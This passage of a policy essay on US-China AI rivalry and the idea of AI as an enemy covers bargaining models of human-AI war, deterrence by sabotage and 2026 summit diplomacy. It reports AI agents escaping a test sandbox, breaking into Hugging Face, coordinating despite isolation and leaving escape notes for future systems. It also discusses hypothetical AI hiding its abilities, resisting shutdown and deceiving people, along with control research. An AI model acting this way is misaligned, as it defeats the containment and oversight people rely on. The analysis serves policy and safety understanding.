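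But the boys in the camp were thirsty, so none of them could argue that the water shortage was a scare spread by the other side. Governments can and do argue that about the danger from superintelligence. The camp's tasks also gave neither group an advantage over the other, whereas American and Chinese engineers who work together on controlling AI may learn things that help them build it.

The study also had only one pair of groups, and the researchers, posing as camp staff, created both the quarrel and the shortages that ended it. No one could do that for Washington and Beijing. PsyBlog points out that popular accounts usually leave out the two earlier camps, and that in the second of them the boys ganged up on the experimenters. Gina Perry, who studied the archives for her book *The Lost Boys* (2018), found that those boys had made friends before the researchers divided them and came to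 suspect the staff of stirring up trouble. Her finding weakens Sherif's theory that competition reliably produces hostility, but it is a mildly encouraging sign that people may resist a rivalry when they notice someone else is arranging it.

Sherif's common enemy was a group of other boys. Research on larger groups suggests that an outside threat unites people only under certain conditions. *Conflict and Cohesion* (1976), a literature review by the political scientist Arthur Stein, concluded that the group must already have some cohesion, the threat must affect all its members alike, they must believe that acting together would help, and they must have leaders who can hold them together. The United States and China have little cohesion and no common leader. Human extinction would affect them alike, but job losses, cyberattacks and propaganda would not.

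Covid-19 was a recent test of how the United States and China respond to a shared, non-human enemy. In March 2020 Trump was calling it "the Chinese virus", while a spokesman for China's foreign ministry suggested that the American army might have brought it to Wuhan. Each government blamed the other for the outbreak. They would find that even easier with AI, because every dangerous model has a developer based in a particular country.

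### Would people and AI fight?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, takes the idea of AI as an enemy literally. He considers AI systems that are about as powerful as people, have goals that conflict with ours, and can plan around what we will do. He asks whether the conflict would become violent. Most conflicts don't, because war destroys things that the two sides could have shared.

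He uses the bargaining model of war that James Fearon published in 1995, in which two sides divide a pot worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes whatever the war doesn't destroy. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the pot and each side has an even chance of winning. Each then expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4.

Peace fails if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division of a pot of 1 can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements would be especially likely here. Test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would do in a war, the two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, and either might bluff. Many people would also be overconfident, because they are used to thinking of AI as a docile tool.

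Peace can also fail when both sides agree on the odds of winning a war but know that those odds will change. In an example with invented numbers, a pot is worth 1 this year and another 1 next year, and a war now would settle who gets both but destroy a fifth of each. People have a 90 per cent chance of winning now but only 10 per cent next year, because the AI systems keep improving. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to them. If they keep the peace, they can expect at most the whole pot this year and 0.28 next year, when the AI systems could get 0.72 by fighting. That adds up to 1.28, so people would attack even if the AI systems offered them all of this year's pot. The AI systems might promise them more next year, but nobody could hold them to it.

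AI systems that foresaw a human attack would have a reason to strike first, though they would hardly want war for its own sake. This is a security dilemma between people and machines instead of two states. Goldstein compares it to Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which was meant to prevent a shift in power. A weak AI might do better to hide its abilities until its odds improved, and people who suspected this would have even more reason to act early.

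Some compromises would shift the balance of power. People might want a switch that turns the AI off, and the AI might want to be free to improve itself. Whichever side gives way becomes weaker in every later dispute, as an army does when it gives up the hill that overlooks the battlefield.

Once a war began, it might be hard to limit. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought only in Korea, partly because a border is an obvious place to stop. Goldstein, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, thinks enemies need such obvious stopping places, which work best when both sides have something similar to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and the data centres they run on may be inside human cities. In Goldstein's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side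 should therefore hold back only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will.

As remedies, Goldstein proposes better measurement of what AI systems can do and limits on how fast they improve. In the example above, limits would remove the reason to attack. If people's chance of winning stayed at 90 per cent, the two sides could split each year's pot so that each got more than it expected from fighting. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would have much the same effect, although they propose it because nobody can yet control superintelligence, not because they expect to bargain with one. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems property rights, so that they gain from trade, and even their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. That could make peace more stable if the systems were about as strong as people and stayed so, but if they were still growing stronger,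 it would give them resources and a base that they could use in a war.

Goldstein's two sides are "AI" and "humanity", but people have never fought a war as one side. A government losing to its human rival might ally with AI systems instead of attacking them. Goldstein himself suggests giving each AI system a strong national identity as part of a human state, to make it harder for AI systems to unite against people. American and Chinese AI systems would then be on opposite sides, continuing the rivalry that Gates and Friedman hoped a common enemy would end.

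### The ants did nothing wrong

In 2015, Stephen Hawking argued that the real risk from advanced AI is competence, not malice. He gave the example of an engineer who floods an anthill to build a dam but isn't at war with the ants.

Goldstein also uses the example of ant-hills, to show where his model stops applying. It does not cover a system vastly stronger than people, which could win with almost no losses and would have little reason to bargain. If people had a 1 per cent chance of winning, 1 per cent of whatever was at stake would be enough to keep them from fighting, and the AI might not bother to offer even that. A system much weaker than people may behave badly but can't wage war. The idea of AI as an enemy therefore fits systems between these extremes, and nobody knows how long AI would stay in that range. If an intelligence explosion took months, there might be little time for either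 war or diplomacy.

The anthill comparison can also mislead, because people can switch off a computer but ants can't switch off an engineer. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches it off. An AI that began with no interest in people might therefore resist or deceive them, and its victims would struggle to tell this from hatred. The distinction between indifference and hatred matters for prevention. Threats and concessions might influence an enemy, but a machine whose developers rewarded the wrong thing needs different training before it becomes powerful.

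### The Hugging Face break-in

The incident of July 2026 is the best-known case so far of AI agents doing something that would have counted as an attack if people had done it. OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking and had turned off many of their normal safeguards. The models escaped a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet and broke into Hugging Face.

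Some of the details fit the idea of misaligned AI as an enemy. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that they had exchanged messages although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. The agents coordinated without a government. Goldstein had expected people to object that AI systems, lacking one, could not act together well enough to fight. Rogoff adds in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* that one model reportedly left notes on how future systems could get out more easily.

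The agents were not trying to hurt Hugging Face. OpenAI described them as looking for the solutions to the test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how it was scored. In both accounts, they were trying to do well at a task people had set them. Rogoff, an economist, blames human error and hubris rather than malice, and compares the incident to the unproven theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. The incident fits the description of misaligned AI better than that of an enemy, because the agents pursued a result in a way that nobody wanted. But it is one case, from a test in which developers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, so it can't show what a system with longer-term goals would do.

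In a brief for the UN, its scientific panel on AI treated the break-in as evidence about the risk of losing human control of AI. According to Borenstein, the panel warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The warning does not depend on the AI being hostile.

### What the picture costs

Calling the agents enemies makes OpenAI look like one of their victims, even though it made them, removed the safeguards and built the enclosure that failed. A company that wants to avoid liability therefore has reason to blame an alien mind rather than a design fault. Friedman partly avoids this problem by also accusing AI companies in both countries of hiding how little they understand their own models. Goldstein worries that politicians, too, might blame AI systems for lost jobs and start a war with them as a diversion.

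Governments usually assign enemies to the armed forces. Soldiers and intelligence agencies could help protect power grids and water systems, which is the first thing Friedman asks for. But they can't fix a model's training, they keep their failures secret, and they are likely to want a powerful AI of their own to fight a hostile one. CBS News reports that in September 2026 Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather have "American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". His remark replaces the common enemy with two national arsenals. The phrase "killer robots" makes this easy because it can also mean weapons that governments would buy and use on purpose. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was referring to such weapons, which make life-and-death decisions, when he told the General Assembly the same month that killer robots must have no place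 in our future.

Seeing AI as an enemy can also make people give up on bargaining, if they imagine a machine from a film that nobody can reason with. Goldstein worries instead that officials who see AI only as a tool will never consider making a deal with it. He thinks it would be better to regard AI systems as opponents with interests of their own, because people do make peace with opponents. His advice assumes that the systems have stable interests and can keep a promise, and we can't learn much about either from the agents in July.

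Engineers can plan for an AI model to act as an enemy without believing that it is one. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, assumed that a strong model might be trying to sabotage the code it wrote. They had people play the part of such a model while a weaker, trusted model and a few human checks looked for the sabotage. A bank similarly designs its vault to guard against theft by staff without accusing them of it. Engineers who work this way don't have to settle whether the model means harm, and they remain responsible if the checks fail.

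Talk of hostile AI may also affect how AI behaves. Language models learn from text written by people, and much of what people write about AI describes it turning against its makers. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the effect of such text by training models of about seven billion parameters on different mixtures of text. Models trained on more text about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions more often. When the researchers added text about AI behaving well, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training in how to behave as an assistant reduced the differences but did not remove them.

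A model with seven billion parameters is small by current standards, and answering a question about a scenario is different from acting in the world. People also need not stop writing about the danger, since developers choose the training data and can leave out stories about killer robots, or add enough stories about AI that behaves well to offset them.

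## Policies that compete and cooperate at once

On 20 November 2026 Donald Trump told reporters that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" for AI. At the same press conference he said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his government's abbreviation for super intelligence (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Most governments and companies want both to win the AI race and to escape a shared danger, but a measure that helps with one often hinders the other.

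### Threatening to sabotage the winner

One proposal would use the rivalry itself to hold both sides back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if a state rushing to build superintelligence loses control of it, everyone may die, and if the state keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and a government that expects sabotage has good reason not to start. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

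The threats escalate in steps. First, spies read the messages of a laboratory's staff. Next, insiders or hackers secretly spoil a training run or make chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Then come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, followed by missile strikes and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that missile strikes would be needed. They also doubt that a government could escape these threats by building its data centres deep underground, which could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, cost several hundred billion dollars, and still leave them open to spies and hackers.

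Rivals would have to cooperate to keep such a standoff stable. Each would need to know what the other regards as grounds for sabotage, and both would build data centres far from cities. They would agree not to fortify them, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The threat of sabotage would also give each side leverage to demand inspections, so that neither attacked a data centre that was only running a chatbot. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that an AI inspector might one day read a laboratory's code and report only whether the laboratory was obeying the rules. The rivals would also cooperate to keep advanced chips away from terrorists, while competing to make chips and AI weapons.

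The plan relies on fear instead of a treaty to limit AI development. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without the threat of force would be ineffective. They also reject an American Manhattan Project because satellites could easily detect it and China could attack it.

Whether a government would carry out the threat depends partly on how much harm it would suffer in retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's project would do 100 units of harm if it ended in domination or loss of control. A cyberattack has a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project and brings 5 units of harm in retaliation, while a missile strike has an 80 per cent chance and brings 40. If the attacker thinks the bad outcome is 30 per cent likely, the cyberattack prevents 6 units of harm on average,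 so it is barely worthwhile, and the strike prevents 24, so it is not. At 60 per cent, the strike becomes the better choice. So the threats that governments would most readily carry out may be the least effective, and the more effective ones become credible only when a government thinks the bad outcome is likely. Fear of the rival and fear of its AI both raise that estimate.

History gives the plan mixed support. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States found that it could live with a nuclear-armed China, though it might not have expected to.

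*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), which Michael Mazarr wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, also makes his objection that a threat to strike first reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubts that rivals could tell when a project had crossed the line, or could count on sabotage to do more than delay it. Everyone can see a nuclear explosion, but a laboratory may pass, without any outward sign, from using AI as an assistant to letting it run the research. David Abecassis, who helped draft the treaty to halt the race, responded in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that governments would need clearer and earlier red lines. If they wait until AI is improving itself, they may have no time to act.

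Secret sabotage can also be mistaken for an ordinary bug. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which Hendrycks and his co-authors count as useful cover for an attacker, but a government that doesn't recognize the sabotage learns nothing about its rival's resolve. A government that expects sabotage may make the worse mistake of taking an ordinary bug for an attack. Tampering with a model's weights or data might also leave it working but less predictable, which would be counterproductive when people already fear they can't control it.

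Mazarr advises the United States to hide and harden its data centres, but MAIM depends on them staying exposed, so a government cannot follow both. MAIM seems the better guide if one side could suddenly gain total dominance, while Mazarr's advice seems better if AI advances in many small steps.

### Slowing down while ahead

In July 2026, employees of American laboratories including Anthropic and OpenAI called for "pacing the frontier" to manage the global risks of advanced AI, as ThePrint noted in its preview of the US-China talks. That September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

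The first step is the easiest, because a company can let evaluators in and keep training at full speed. The second requires competitors to hold back together, since any company that did so alone would lose customers, and this coordination might need the government's permission under antitrust law. The third requires the Chinese government's cooperation.

Amodei also wants the democracies to stay ahead of China. This is consistent with wanting to slow down if superintelligence can be controlled and haste makes control less likely. Someone who believes that can want a lead because it gives them time, as Aschenbrenner did. The two positions would be harder to reconcile if control were impossible, because there would be nothing to gain from reaching superintelligence first, or if haste did not threaten control, because there would be less reason to slow down.

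Like the high-enmity government in the race model, a person can fear both China and the technology without contradiction. Someone with both fears will badly want an agreement but find it hard to trust one.

A fairer complaint is that companies can issue warnings without giving anything up. A company that believes its own warnings should be willing to give up some of the lead it asks the government to protect, and letting evaluators in doesn't reduce that lead. If estimates of how much a slowdown would shrink the lead are roughly right, American companies could slow down a good deal and stay ahead of China. Fear of China alone would then not explain a refusal to slow down, though fear of each other might.

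Alexandr Wang has held most of the positions in this debate. As head of Scale AI he warned Congress about Chinese spending, then helped write the proposal for deterrence by sabotage. By November 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer, and he published an essay calling it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wanted AI researchers to leave the "default path". He may well be sincere, but Meta is one of the companies on that path, and its chief executive had asked the government that August to help slow geopolitical rivals.

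China may not see pacing with a lead as restraint. By the logic of MAIM, a slow American project that ends in an American superintelligence threatens China as much as a fast one, so China would have the same reason to sabotage it. Chip controls help with Amodei's second step, because American companies can slow down with less risk, but they make the third harder, because they look like containment. An American government that wanted both steps would have to tell China what China would get at the end.

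### Three summits in one year

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the delegations differed because China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once treated climate talks, while the Americans treated them as a matter of national security and technology governance.

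Later that year, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The one-sentence promise outlasted the Geneva channel, which might have built on it but ended with the change of American president.

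Trump and Xi agreed to restart official AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks while incidents multiplied. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), wants practical cooperation alongside competition. An American speaker in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) likewise said that such talks rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust.

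The new dialogue met for the first time that September, around Xi's visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Trump was rejecting guardrails in public while his officials discussed them. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). A day later, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a new channel for communicating about incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

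According to China's account of the September talks, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Before the talks, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side was worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. That concern is striking because American companies have spent years telling Congress that rules would help China. China may want more rules for American companies because it is a rival, but it would also suffer if an American model escaped.

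On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders were gathering. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump as he called Xi his friend. Their departments had helped draft the rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

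Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the words of Global Times (2026). At the APEC meeting, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but added that "we have to watch it". The Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting records both men calling for cooperation on AI but names no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out.

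The next day, Trump announced joint guardrails. This sounds like a reversal, though his statements are easier to reconcile if "globalist" means rules that other countries help to write. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

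The Chinese and American governments both combine competition with cooperation, but they differ on which comes first. In Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Xi wants cooperation as the mainstay, with "moderate competition". When CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could win the AI race and still work with China, he put the race first. He said the country "must stay ahead" because American frontier laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that keeping people in charge of major military operations had nothing to do with competition.

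So far Bessent's separation has held, in that a new chip rule did not stop Xi from offering to work together on AI three days later. China has often refused to separate issues, as it did over climate. But this was an easy test, because the leaders had agreed on so little that Beijing had hardly anything to withhold. China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures over the chip rule, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs and the truce were expected to be on the agenda, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

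### What rivals can agree on

A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a broad framework for cooperation unrealistic and prefers cooperation in narrow areas where both sides clearly share a risk. Her examples include technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, crisis simulations, and ways to communicate about incidents. Realists would see an advantage in such measures because they leave each side's relative position almost unchanged.

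| Form of cooperation | What each side gives up | What it needs to check | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | Some embarrassment, and perhaps a clue to what its AI can do | Little, since a warning is useful even from a rival | Agreed in September, with no public rule on which incidents count |
| Shared testing methods | Little, unless a test shows others how to do harm | Nothing, since it can try the method itself | Proposed by scholars on both sides |
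| Human control of weapons | Speed in battle | Software and orders that inspectors can't easily see | Announced by Bessent, but in no written statement |
| Limits on development | Possibly its lead | Chips, data centres and perhaps researchers | No agreement; "joint guardrails" undefined |

Of these policies, warnings between rivals have the best record. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, though both were still adding to their arsenals. AI makes such warnings more necessary because the victim of a break-in by a foreign AI system cannot tell whether the system acted on its own or on a government's orders. A text from CISS warns that deeply distrustful powers could easily mistake an AI cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If the OpenAI agents that broke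 into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that nobody in Washington had ordered it.

But the governments have not made clear what would count as an incident or what each would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Companies usually learn of an incident before officials do and may not want to report it. The channel would also work badly alongside a policy of covert sabotage. If American officials had said openly that they might disguise attacks as malfunctions, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe an American report of a malfunction.

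Testing methods are easier to share than training methods, because a government can learn how to spot a dangerous model without learning how to build one. The exceptions are tests of the most dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen, where a detailed test might serve as instructions. Singer's remark suggests that China would welcome evidence that American models had passed serious tests. Samm Sacks, also quoted by ThePrint, expected little from the September talks but thought a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring safety incidents would be an important start. Scientists could begin this work without a summit, and it would probably survive a dispute over chips better than a signed agreement would.

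American and Chinese leaders have affirmed human control of weapons twice, in Lima in 2024 and in Shenzhen in 2026, but the newer version is loosely worded. Bessent said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and in the same sentence that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first rule would stop a drone from choosing its own target, while the second would allow it in any attack that was not major, and nobody has defined "major". The looser reading fits American policy better. Seven weeks earlier Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. In late November *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

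Xi's phrase, AI that "always remains under human control", covers more than Bessent's because it would also rule out a civilian model escaping from its makers. But it may cover less than it seems to, since a government can use AI that is firmly under its control to watch its own citizens.

Even a vague promise may help commanders resist pressure to automate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. Without clear limits, he thinks, commanders in wartime could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Neither side can inspect the other's command system, so each would keep the promise mainly out of self-interest. Every general has some reason to want weapons that wait for orders, but less reason if waiting would mean defeat.

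Limits on development are harder to agree on. They could take away the leader's advantage, they need inspectors, and the American president currently thinks that whoever wins the technology wins everything. The closest thing to such a limit between the two countries is the fear of sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, if that fear exists. One country might limit its own development first. After Wang published his essay, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Such a law would not need China's agreement, but its opponents could quote Bessent, who says that America's safety depends on its laboratories staying at the frontier.
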